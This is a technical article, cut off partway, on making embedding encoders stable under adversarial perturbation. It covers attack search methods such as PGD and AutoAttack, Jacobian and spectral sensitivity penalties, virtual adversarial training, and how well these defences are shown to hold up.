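# Training embeddings to stay stable under adversarial perturbation: sensitivity penalties and how well they hold up

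## Embeddings, small perturbations and how stability is measured

An embedding is a vector, typically several hundred to a few thousand numbers long, that a neural network called an encoder computes from an image, a text or a sound. Training gives inputs with similar meanings nearby vectors. A photograph of a dog lands near other photographs of dogs and, if the encoder handles several kinds of input, near the word "dog" and a recording of barking. Software can then compare meanings by comparing vectors. But a change to the input too small for a person to notice can move the vector a long way. Researchers have proposed many training methods that penalise such movement. How much protection they give depends on who or what chooses the change, and on how thoroughly anyone has searched for a harmful one.

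### What systems do with an embedding

The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\langle u,v\rangle}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ that map into one shared space. To sort a picture x into categories the model wasn't trained on ("zero-shot" classification), a program embeds a sentence t_k for each category k, such as "A photo of a cat", and picks the category with the largest cos(φ(x), ψ(t_k)). For retrieval, the program similarly embeds a query and returns the stored items whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

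Since both procedures use nothing but the embedding, a limit on how far the embedding moves also limits the damage. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, prove an inequality of this kind in order to compare an encoder before and after retraining, and it holds for any two image vectors. If e is the clean embedding and e′ the perturbed one, then for every text t

$$|\cos(e',\psi(t))-\cos(e,\psi(t))|\;\le\;\frac{2\,\|e'-e\|_2}{\max(\|e\|_2,\|e'\|_2)}$$

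Suppose an embedding e has length 10 and moves by 0.5. Its cosine similarity to any label then changes by at most 0.1, so an image whose best label leads the runner-up by more than 0.2 keeps that label. An embedding can also move far without changing any cosine similarity, if it only grows longer. That movement still affects systems that use the raw vector without dividing by its length.

Training an encoder is expensive, so developers commonly download one, leave its weights unchanged ("frozen") and train a smaller model on top. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two language models that answer questions about pictures, both use CLIP's frozen image encoder. Every system built on an encoder inherits its instability. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on DINOv2, Meta's family of image encoders. They computed perturbations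 using only the smallest DINOv2 encoder, not the systems built on it, and held the root-mean-square change to about 1% of the pixel range. The accuracy of a classifier built on the encoder fell from 96.3% to 0.1%. The score of a segmentation system, which labels every pixel, fell from 81.4 to 11.6. In an image search, mean average precision on the easiest queries fell from 82.1 to 0.6.

For comparison, a perturbation aimed at the segmentation system itself did slightly more harm to segmentation (9.2) but left the classifier at 40.6%. Attacking the encoder harms a wider range of tasks than attacking a single task's system. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) reports similarly broad effects for CLIP and other vision transformers, including on captioning and depth estimation.

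Retraining the encoder partly breaks the link. In tests by Pulfer and colleagues, a DINOv2 classifier correctly labelled 92.4% of attacked images after full fine-tuning, compared with 10.4% after a method that trains only small added matrices. However, the attacker had only the public weights. An attack would be easier for someone who had the retrained weights.

### Random noise and the worst case

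A perturbation is the difference between a changed input and the original. Random noise is a perturbation drawn without regard to the model. A worst-case perturbation is the one that does the most harm within the perturbation budget ε, which is the maximum size allowed under a stated norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so ε = 8/255 lets every colour value in an image change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

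The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms allow quite different perturbations. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 × 3), and changing each by the full ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74. That is more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 that Croce and Hein (2020) use for images of this size in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without its norm and ε.

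Why random noise and the worst case differ so much is easiest to see in a linear map. Take an "encoder" that outputs the single number w·x, where x has d coordinates, and add noise n of length ε in a uniformly random direction. Turn the axes so that w lies along the first one. The output then shifts by ‖w‖ times the first coordinate of n. The squares of all d coordinates of n sum to ε², and by symmetry each averages ε²/d, so the typical (root-mean-square) shift is

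$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\|w\|_2}{\sqrt d}$$

An attacker who points n along w gets a shift of ε‖w‖₂, the most that any perturbation of that length can produce. This is √d times the typical shift from a random perturbation of the same length, or about 55 times for the 3,072 values of the small image.

Suppose ‖w‖₂ = 1 and a decision flips once the output moves by 0.1. Random noise of length 0.5 typically moves the output by 0.009, so a tester could draw such noise for years without seeing a flip, even though an attacker needs a perturbation of length only 0.1.

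The result is similar under an ℓ∞ budget. The attacker changes every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the output by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Random noise that adds or subtracts ε at each coordinate with equal probability typically shifts the output by ε‖w‖₂. The ratio of the two shifts is again √d when the weights have equal magnitude, and it is smaller when a few weights dominate.

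Deep networks are not linear, but the √d factor carries over to them fairly well. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that for linear classifiers random noise must be on the order of √d times as long as the smallest harmful perturbation, and that the same holds for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve little. They also show that the factor is √(d/m) when the attacker can choose the worst direction within a random m-dimensional subspace. On four image networks, for subspaces as small as a hundredth of the full dimension, the measured factor averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. An attacker limited to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation about ten times the minimum length, which may still be invisible in a large photograph. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers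 to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, also finds √d scaling under other noise distributions for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights.

Many training penalties measure sensitivity under random noise or at unperturbed inputs, including penalties on the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the embedding with respect to the input. In the linear example, reducing sensitivity to noise also protects against an attacker. Halving the response to noise requires halving ‖w‖₂, which halves the worst-case response too, although the attacker keeps the 55-fold advantage. This protection is not guaranteed in a deep network. Training might make the embedding less sensitive in nearly every direction but leave it highly sensitive in one, or reduce sensitivity at the training points but leave it high a short distance away.

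### Searching for the worst perturbation

A formula gives the worst perturbation direction for a linear function w·x, but finding it for a deep network requires a search. The most demanding setting is a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the weights and the defence. In weaker settings, the attacker can only send queries, or can only craft perturbations on a different model and hope that they transfer.

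The standard white-box search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its update for an ℓ∞ budget as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

Here L is the loss that the attacker wants to raise, θ the model's weights, y the correct label and α the step size. Each round computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves every pixel value by α in the direction that increases the loss, then applies the projection Π, which clips any value that is more than ε from the original. A single step of size ε is an older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

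Mądry and colleagues took five test images from each of two datasets and ran PGD on each image from 100,000 random starting points within the budget. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. They conceded that there could be isolated points with much higher loss that gradient search does not find.

PGD as written needs a label y. An encoder has no labels, and an attacker on an encoder does not need any. There are two versions of the label-free attack, where f is the encoder and δ the perturbation:

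- The untargeted attack pushes the embedding away from its clean value, by making ‖f(x+δ) − f(x)‖₂ as large as possible or the cosine between the two as small as possible.
- The targeted attack pulls the embedding towards that of a chosen target y_t, by minimising 1 − cos(f(x+δ), f(y_t)).

PGD solves both, with the new objective in place of L. In the untargeted version, the search should start slightly away from the clean input, because the distance from the clean embedding has zero slope there and gives the search no direction to follow. Pulfer and colleagues subtract the average embedding before computing cosines, because some encoders produce vectors that all lie well off to one side of the origin, which makes every pair look similar.

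The targeted version gives the attacker more control. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, used it on encoders that place images, sounds and text in one space, so an attacker can perturb a picture to bring its embedding close to that of a chosen sentence. Matching inputs of different types are only loosely aligned in this space, and the perturbed picture can end up closer to the sentence than any unaltered picture of what the sentence describes. A search engine using these embeddings would then rank the perturbed picture first.

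### Scoring a defence

The most common score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a system still handles correctly after a stated attack at a stated budget. Measuring it for an encoder requires a task that uses the embeddings, such as zero-shot classification with CLIP. Robust accuracy does not measure tolerance of blur, compression and other ordinary damage. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) score the two kinds of robustness separately across 326 image models. Attacks reduced one DINOv2 classifier's accuracy to 0.1%, but it kept 95.8% accuracy after heavy JPEG compression.

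Robust accuracy is only as good as the attack behind it. The notorious failure is gradient masking, a distortion of the loss surface that makes gradient attacks fail although harmful inputs still exist. It can happen by accident. Croce and Hein work through an example with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

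where the z_i are the network's raw scores for each class and the p_i the probabilities it derives from them. Multiply every score by 1,000. All decisions stay the same, but p_y goes to 1 and the other probabilities to 0, and the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. PGD then stands still and reports a robust model. One survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), puts the toll at seven of nine uncertified defences from a single 2018 conference.

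Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to catch such cases without hand-tuning. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as robust only if all four fail.

| Part | How it searches | Uses gradients |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | PGD with momentum; the step size starts at 2ε and halves when progress stalls | yes |
| APGD on the targeted DLR loss | the same search towards each of nine wrong labels, with a loss that rescaling the scores cannot change | yes |
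| Targeted FAB | looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of nine wrong labels | yes |
| Square Attack | random search with 5,000 queries to the model | no |

Using a variety of attacks matters because each attack does poorly on some models. Across the deterministic models tested, APGD on cross-entropy overstated robust accuracy by as much as 89 percentage points relative to the best single attack, Square Attack by up to 70 and FAB by up to 59. The error for APGD with the DLR loss was always less than 12 points.

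AutoAttack's inventors recommend it as a minimum test. It requires class scores, so it can test an encoder only through a classifier added on top, and it does not adapt to particular defences. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models, lists the best known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Plain PGD can be adequate for broad comparisons. Hesse and colleagues drew very similar conclusions from a score based on FGSM and PGD as from AutoAttack. That agreement gives little assurance that PGD is adequate for testing a single defence, because masking is a fault of individual models.

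### Upper and lower bounds

A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that there is none, because a better search might have found one. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) notes how hard it is to recognise a weak attack as weak. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, since stronger attacks can only lower it. A certificate, which is a mathematical proof covering every perturbation within the budget, gives a lower bound, since some inputs that the proof fails to cover may be safe anyway. For the distance an embedding can move, the largest movement that an attack finds is instead a lower bound on the worst movement, and a certificate gives an upper bound.

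The gap between proven robustness and robustness measured by attacks can be narrow or wide. For one classifier of handwritten digits, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, Croce and Hein give a proven accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy is uncertain by only 0.64 points. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports a wider gap for another digit classifier. Its proof ruled out any change of label for ℓ∞ perturbations up to 0.031 on average, while the smallest label-changing perturbations that attacks found averaged 0.129. Between those two sizes, the proof and the attacks leave open whether a perturbation can change the label.

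## What the mathematics says a sensitivity penalty controls

A sensitivity penalty is a term in the training loss that grows when small changes to an encoder's input change its output. The oldest way to impose one is to add random noise to the training inputs. A short calculation shows that this noise controls a different property of the encoder from the worst-case change in output that an attacker looks for.

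### Noise as a penalty on the Jacobian

Let f be the encoder and J its Jacobian at an input x, with a row for each coordinate of the embedding and a column for each coordinate of the input. Now add noise n whose coordinates are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². For small noise, f(x+n) ≈ f(x) + Jn, so the average squared movement of the embedding is

$$\mathbb E\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|_2^2\approx\mathbb E\big[n^\top J^\top J\,n\big]=\sum_{i,j}(J^\top J)_{ij}\,\mathbb E[n_in_j]=\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$$

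The terms with i ≠ j drop out because the noise coordinates are independent, which leaves σ² times the sum of the squared entries of J. The square root of that sum is the Frobenius norm, ‖J‖_F. The formula is exact for a linear encoder at any noise level.

This covers a loss that charges for movement directly. More often, developers feed a network noisy inputs and ask it for the usual target t, with no explicit penalty anywhere. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that the same penalty appears anyway. His derivation needs one more term of the Taylor series, because the second-order term also contributes at order σ²:

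$$f_k(x+n)\approx f_k(x)+\sum_i n_i\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}+\frac12\sum_{i,j}n_in_j\frac{\partial^2 f_k}{\partial x_i\partial x_j}$$

Substitute this into the squared error and average over the noise. Terms with a single n_i vanish, which leaves

$$\mathbb E\|f(x+n)-t\|_2^2\approx\|f(x)-t\|_2^2+\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2+\sigma^2\sum_k\big(f_k(x)-t_k\big)\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 f_k}{\partial x_i^2}$$

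(Bishop puts a factor of ½ in front of the whole error. He also prints the last term with a further ½ that the expansion doesn't produce, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it.)

The last term is a problem because it can be negative without limit. Bishop eliminates it by considering only the end of training. The function that minimises squared error gives the average target for each input, and small noise shifts that minimum by an amount of order σ². At the minimum, f_k(x) − t_k therefore averages to order σ², and the whole term is of order σ⁴. This holds even when individual errors are large, as long as they average out.

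Noise training and Jacobian-penalty training have the same minimum to order σ² if the noise is small, there is plenty of data, and the network is flexible enough to represent the average target. The two losses differ away from the minimum.

Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, extend the calculation to correlated noise. With covariance matrix Σ, the penalty becomes ½gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of the classifier's log-probability for the correct label. They estimate Σ from perturbations that real attacks produce, so the penalty is strongest for sensitivity to the patterns most common in those attacks. They drop the second derivatives by assuming that the classifier is close to the best possible one, much as Bishop does.

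### Denoising and contractive autoencoders

The equivalence carries over to networks trained without labels. An autoencoder joins an encoder f to a decoder g, which tries to rebuild the input from the embedding. Its output is the reconstruction r(x) = g(f(x)). A denoising autoencoder receives a noisy copy of x and has to return the clean x, so the target is the input itself. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, prove that for Gaussian noise its loss equals

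$$\mathbb E\Big[\|r(x)-x\|_2^2+\sigma^2\Big\|\frac{\partial r(x)}{\partial x}\Big\|_F^2\Big]+o(\sigma^2)$$

where o(σ²) stands for terms that become negligible beside σ² as the noise shrinks. Their assumption is that r(x) tends to x as σ goes to zero. The reconstruction error multiplies the second derivatives here too, so the awkward term again disappears.

Alain and Bengio also derive the best possible reconstruction, which shows where the autoencoder remains sensitive after training. For normally distributed data with variance v along some direction, the reconstruction responds to movement in that direction at the rate v/(v+σ²). With σ = 0.1, the response is 0.99 where the data have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.5 where they have a standard deviation of 0.1. The autoencoder becomes less sensitive in directions where inputs hardly vary, but stays sensitive in directions that distinguish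 inputs from one another, because it couldn't reconstruct them otherwise. An attacker can still move the output by changing the input in one of those distinguishing directions.

A penalty on the Jacobian of r can leave the embedding sensitive to perturbation, because that Jacobian is the product of the decoder's Jacobian and the encoder's. If the encoder f multiplies its input by 10 and the decoder g divides by 10, the reconstruction is perfect and r has derivative 1, just as it would if f and g each left the input unchanged. But the raw embedding moves ten times as far for the same change in input.

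Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, therefore penalise the encoder's own Jacobian. Their contractive autoencoder minimises

$$\sum_x\Big(L\big(x,g(f(x))\big)+\lambda\,\|J_f(x)\|_F^2\Big)$$

where L is the reconstruction error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The encoder is a single layer h = s(Wx + b), with s the logistic sigmoid, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The derivative of s is s(1 − s), so the entry of the Jacobian for unit j and input i is h_j(1 − h_j)W_ji, and the penalty has a closed form:

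$$\|J_f(x)\|_F^2=\sum_j\big(h_j(1-h_j)\big)^2\sum_iW_{ji}^2$$

This takes about as much computation as the embedding itself. For a deep encoder there is no such shortcut, but if v is a random vector of independent standard normal numbers, ‖Jᵀv‖² is an unbiased estimate of ‖J‖²_F. Each draw of v takes one backward pass through the network.

Training can reduce the sigmoid penalty by shrinking the weights or by pushing units towards 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. For a linear encoder, shrinking the weights is the only option, and the penalty is identical to ordinary weight decay. A sigmoid unit at h = 0.99 contributes about 640 times less to the penalty than one at h = 0.5 with the same weights. However, the flat region may not extend far.

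### Why the penalty alone leads to collapse

An encoder that gives every input the same embedding has J = 0 everywhere, so it achieves the lowest possible penalty, but it is useless. This is called collapse, and it is an optimal solution for any training method that rewards only stability. The training loss therefore needs a second term that is high for a constant encoder.

Rifai and colleagues rely on reconstruction to keep embeddings distinct, since no decoder can rebuild different inputs from one embedding. But with reconstruction alone, a linear encoder could shrink its output tenfold and let the decoder enlarge it again, cutting the penalty a hundredfold with no loss of accuracy. To prevent this, they tie the weights. The decoder must use the transpose of the encoder's weight matrix, so its weights shrink whenever the encoder's do.

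Another option is to contrast each input with others. The loss trains the encoder to identify an input's partner, such as another view of the same photograph, among N candidates by similarity. A collapsed encoder gives all N candidates the same similarity, so it performs at chance level, and the usual cross-entropy loss is log N, or about 5.5 for 256 candidates.

When a good encoder f₀ already exists, a developer can instead anchor the new one to it by penalizing ‖f(x+δ) − f₀(x)‖², where δ is the perturbation used in training. A constant encoder minimizes this loss by outputting the mean of the old embeddings, and its loss then equals their full variance. The anchor also fixes the length of the embeddings, whereas a penalty on raw movement can be lowered by shrinking them. Dividing every embedding by ten cuts the squared movement by a factor of 100 but changes no cosine similarity, either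 before or after an attack.

None of these terms rules out partial collapse. In the normally distributed example above, the response v/(v+σ²) falls to 0.1 when σ is three times the standard deviation of the data in that direction. Strong penalties therefore first suppress the directions in which the data varies least, whether or not those directions carry meaning.

### From the average to the worst case

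The Frobenius norm measures the average response to noise. For the worst case, start with a single number, the loss L, and let g be its gradient with respect to the input. To first order, L(x+δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, which is the linear encoder w·x again with g in place of w. The worst case under an ℓ∞ budget therefore has the same form:

$$g\cdot\delta\;\le\;\sum_i|g_i|\,|\delta_i|\;\le\;\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|=\varepsilon\|g\|_1$$

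The FGSM perturbation, δ_i = ε·sign(g_i), reaches this bound. Under an ℓ2 budget the worst increase is ε‖g‖₂. In general, the worst increase under an ℓp budget depends on the dual norm of the gradient, ‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. A developer who penalises the ℓ2 norm of the gradient but faces an ℓ∞ attacker has therefore penalised the wrong norm, and the relevant one, ‖g‖₁, can be larger by a factor of up to √d.

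An embedding is a vector, so there is no single gradient to follow. To first order it moves by Jδ, and the question is how long Jδ can be. The singular value decomposition answers it. For any matrix J there are perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, … of length one which J stretches by factors s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, the singular values, and whose images are again perpendicular. If δ has component c_i along v_i, then ‖Jδ‖² = Σ s_i²c_i². With the total Σ c_i² limited to ε², the attacker does best by spending the whole budget on v₁:

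$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\|J\delta\|_2=\varepsilon\,s_1$$

The largest singular value s₁ is the spectral norm of J. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of all the squared singular values. Two encoders can therefore agree on the Frobenius norm and differ on the spectral norm, as two small diagonal Jacobians illustrate:

| | J = diag(1,1,1,1) | J = diag(2,0,0,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Frobenius norm | 4 | 4 |
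| Mean squared movement under noise of variance σ² | 4σ² | 4σ² |
| Largest movement within an ℓ2 budget ε | ε | 2ε |

A noise penalty is the same for both encoders, although an attacker can move the second one's output twice as far. Under noise of length ε, the first encoder's output always moves by exactly ε, while the second's moves by anything from 0 to 2ε. The penalty misses this difference in spread because it measures only the mean square, which is equal for the two. With 512 equal singular values instead of four, the corresponding ratio between the largest movements an attacker can cause is √512, or about 23.

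The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is still an upper bound on s₁, so driving it to nearly zero would drive s₁ there too. But the useful second term in the loss prevents that, and much of the penalty's effect is then to reduce sensitivity in directions that an attacker would ignore.

A penalty on s₁ acts only on the worst direction. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) shows that this penalty is closely related to adversarial training, which trains on perturbations computed afresh against the current model. The theorem concerns ReLU networks, which are linear within each of many small regions of input space. If every input within the budget around x lies in one such region, the attack maximises the distance between clean and perturbed outputs, and its step size tends to infinity, then PGD training is equivalent to penalising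 the largest stretch factor of J, measured in the norms the attack uses. The paper states the result for a classifier's raw scores, but the theorem arguably suits embeddings better, because attacks on encoders maximise this kind of distance while attacks on classifiers usually maximise cross-entropy.

The same paper lists which of these stretch factors can be computed efficiently. For an ℓ2 budget and ℓ2 movement, the factor is the spectral norm, which is easy to compute. For an ℓ∞ budget and ℓ2 movement, a natural way to measure attacks on image embeddings, computing the factor is NP-hard. Even the first-order worst case is then intractable in general, so training has to rely on whatever perturbation PGD finds or on the upper bound ε√d·s₁.

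### Virtual adversarial training

Penalising the worst direction requires finding it for every input at every update. Virtual adversarial training does this with little computation. A first version appeared in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), and Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Virtual Adversarial Training*. Because they wanted to train classifiers on mostly unlabelled data, their attack uses the model's current prediction in place of the correct label. Let D(r) measure how far the predicted probabilities at x + r diverge from those at x, typically by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty is the largest D(r) over all r with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε.

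Like the embedding distance in an untargeted attack, D has zero slope at r = 0, so for small r it is approximately the second-order term, D(r) ≈ ½rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of D at zero. For a given length of r, this term is largest when r points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. Power iteration finds that eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by H and rescaling it, until the fastest-growing component dominates.

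For a 32×32 colour image H has more than nine million entries, but the method never needs to write them down. Near zero the gradient of D at r = ξd, with ξ a small number, is approximately ξHd, which is the required product up to scale. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a random vector d of length one.
2. Compute the gradient of D with respect to r at r = ξd.
3. Rescale the gradient to length one and let it replace d. Repeat from step 2 for a better approximation.
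4. Set r = εd, add D(r) to the training loss and update the weights, treating the prediction at the clean input as a fixed target.

*Uncertainty Sentence Sampling by Virtual Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) writes the update in this form and notes that each further iteration improves the approximation. Miyato and colleagues estimate that the method takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

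For an encoder, the divergence becomes ½‖f(x+r) − f(x)‖². Its matrix of second derivatives at r = 0 is exactly JᵀJ, whose top eigenvector is the direction v₁. Power iteration then multiplies by J and Jᵀ in turn, and the penalty approximates ½ε²s₁². Leaving out steps 2 and 3 gives a plain noise penalty, so the iterations are the only difference between penalizing average-case and worst-case sensitivity.

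Researchers disagree about how many iterations are enough. *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019) reports that Miyato and colleagues found one sufficient in practice. Roth and colleagues (2019) argue that one is generally too few to approximate the worst direction, and that this is why single-step adversarial training fails against iterated attacks.

In a made-up example, J has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 3, the inputs have 3,072 values, and the starting vector has equal components along every singular direction. A perturbation along the starting vector moves the embedding about 6% as far as the worst perturbation of the same size. One iteration raises that to 77%, and two raise it to 99.7%. An unlucky start or closely spaced singular values would slow the search for v₁. The two groups also had different aims. Miyato and colleagues mostly wanted better accuracy on ordinary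 test images, for which an approximation of the worst direction may be enough. Resisting an attacker who will run a hundred steps is a harder requirement.

### Where the first-order picture breaks down

Everything so far rests on a linear approximation at the training inputs. The exact movement of the embedding is an integral along the path from x to x + δ:

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)=\int_0^1J(x+t\delta)\,\delta\;dt$$

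A Jacobian penalty at x constrains the integrand only at t = 0. If the Jacobian changes by at most β per unit of distance, measured in spectral norm, the embedding moves by at most εs₁ + ½βε². The penalty limits only the first term, which can be much smaller than the second. With s₁ = 0.1, β = 10 and ε = 0.5, the first term is 0.05 and the second is 1.25.

This can happen with the sigmoid units of the contractive autoencoder. For example, a unit with a single input, a weight of 10 and an output of 0.99 has a slope of only 0.099 at that point. The linear approximation therefore predicts that lowering the input by 0.46 will lower the output by about 0.05. The output actually falls to 0.50, nearly eleven times the predicted change, because the unit leaves the flat part of its curve. The penalty at the training point is tiny and does not reflect this larger change. The flat region could also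 cause gradient masking.

The accuracy of the linear approximation depends on the training method. Roth and colleagues measured how far a seven-layer image classifier's true output strayed from its linear approximation. An ordinary network developed large singular values a short distance from each test image. After adversarial training, or training with a spectral penalty at each input, the approximation stayed good up to about the budget used in training. The linear theory therefore fits these networks better than ordinary ones, which most need the improvement. One form of the spectral penalty uses ‖f(x+εv₁) − f(x)‖², the squared movement at the edge of the budget, so it partly reflects curvature between x and that edge. A penalty computed only at x may not provide the same benefit.

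A related limit is that the penalty acts near the data. Roth and colleagues found that both methods enlarged the linear regions around test images but had no effect on those around random points. This may be desirable for photographs, but it means the derivation covers an unusual input, or even a new photograph, only if the small Jacobian generalises to it.

The alternative is to bound the Jacobian everywhere by multiplying the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices. This product can greatly overestimate the network's sensitivity at a given input, because it also covers the regions between classes, where a good classifier has to change sharply. Penalising the product hardly changed the singular values in one experiment, but networks designed to satisfy such a bound can have certified robustness.

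The choice between penalising the loss gradient and penalising the embedding is also easy to get wrong. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_xL=J^\top\,\nabla_fL$$

so the loss gradient is small whenever ∇_f L is small, however large J may be. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, point out that this happens as soon as the network fits its training data well. Bishop's own result for cross-entropy shows the size of the effect. Rewritten in terms of the raw score of a two-class network, his noise penalty weights the squared gradient of the score by p(1−p), where p is the predicted probability. The weight is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. The penalty therefore fades by a factor of 25 on inputs that the network classifies confidently, and virtual adversarial training with the Kullback–Leibler divergence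 inherits the same fading.

A penalty on the loss gradient also misses changes in the embedding that don't affect the training task. Suppose an encoder has J = diag(0, 5) and the training loss uses only the first coordinate of the embedding. The loss gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero, but an attacker can still move the second coordinate by 5ε. A search engine or captioning system that relies on that coordinate gets no protection. An encoder meant for many uses therefore needs a penalty on the sensitivity of the embedding itself.

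### Theory of how far the penalty generalises

Recent theory connects noise and worst-case penalties more closely. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, replace the single worst point within a radius ρ with a weighted distribution of points. More harmful points get more weight, and a coefficient η sets how strongly the method discourages unequal weights. As ρ and η both go to zero, the training loss approaches the clean loss plus a penalty whose form depends on their ratio. If η shrinks much faster than ρ, the weights concentrate on the worst points and the penalty is ρ times the dual norm of the loss gradient. If ρ shrinks much faster than η, the weights stay nearly equal and the penalty is proportional to the variance of the gradient's effect over random directions.

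For an ℓ∞ budget, that variance is a third of the squared ℓ2 length of the gradient, which has the same form as an average-case noise penalty. Average-case and worst-case penalties are therefore the two ends of a continuous family. But the results hold only in the limit of small radius, and Wang and colleagues warn that Taylor expansions may be inaccurate at moderate or large radii. The results also concern loss gradients, which have the drawbacks for encoders described above.

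Wu and Li address the other gap, from training inputs to new ones. Their first result bounds the linearised worst-case loss of a classifier under an ℓ2 budget. Let J now be the Jacobian of the class scores and K the most that the loss ℓ can change per unit change in the scores, which for cross-entropy is at most √2. Then

$$\ell+\varepsilon\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2\;\le\;\ell+\varepsilon K\|J\|_F\;\le\;\ell+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}K^2\|J\|_F^2$$

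The first step uses the chain rule and replaces the spectral norm with the larger Frobenius norm, which takes less computation. The second uses the inequality a ≤ ½(1 + a²), which holds for any a. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of J replaces the Frobenius norm. Both are upper bounds on a linear approximation, so neither is a certificate. Wu and Li find them too strong and multiply the penalty by a tunable factor. When the factor is below 1, the upper bound may no longer hold.

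Their main theorems then bound how much higher the penalised loss can be on new data than on N training examples from the same source. The theorems assume ReLU activations, bounded inputs, loss and weights, and an average Jacobian norm that training keeps below some value r. The penalty's contribution to this bound is proportional to r√(P/N), up to a logarithmic factor, where P is the number of weights, so a smaller Jacobian on the training set gives a tighter bound. One step is less rigorous than it appears, because r depends on the training data, whereas the standard argument needs a set of candidate networks fixed in advance. Wu and Li propose treating r as fixed or taking its largest value over possible training sets.

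The numerical limit is too loose to be very informative. Their experiment trains a network with roughly 110,000 weights on 1,000 handwritten digits. At the stronger of the two ℓ2 penalties they tried, the squared Jacobian norm was 3.1. With these values in the formula, the Jacobian term alone allows the loss to rise by nearly 100, while assigning equal probability to all ten digits gives a loss of only 2.3.

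The measurements support the theory only weakly. That penalty cut the squared Jacobian norm about 400-fold, from 1,280 to 3.1, but the drop in PGD accuracy from training to test digits narrowed only from 12.6 to 11.3 percentage points. At an intermediate penalty, the drop was wider, at 13.3 points. Wu and Li note that the unpenalised network's gap looks better than it is because that network was less accurate under attack on its training digits. Test accuracy under the same 20-step attack rose from 69.2% without the penalty to 87.6% with it, but most of that improvement came from fitting the training digits more robustly, which the generalisation theorem doesn't address.

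## Attack tests of penalties computed on clean inputs

A sensitivity penalty takes the least computation when it is computed only at the unperturbed training examples, because training then needs none of the PGD steps used in adversarial training. However, the penalty may flatten the network at those examples and leave it steep a short distance away. Attacks on the trained network can reveal this, but the attacks in early experiments were too weak to be conclusive. In 2024 a gradient penalty came within five percentage points of adversarial training under AutoAttack, but the test evaluated a classifier's decisions and not its embeddings.

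### Early experiments

Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2016), in *Learning Robust Representations of Text*, applied a gradient penalty to text classifiers. A word can't change by a small amount, so they took the gradient further inside the network. Their model turns a sentence into a vector h of 384 numbers, and a final layer uses h to predict a label, such as whether a review is favourable. With λ as the strength of the penalty, the training loss is

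$$L+\lambda\left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\right\|_2$$

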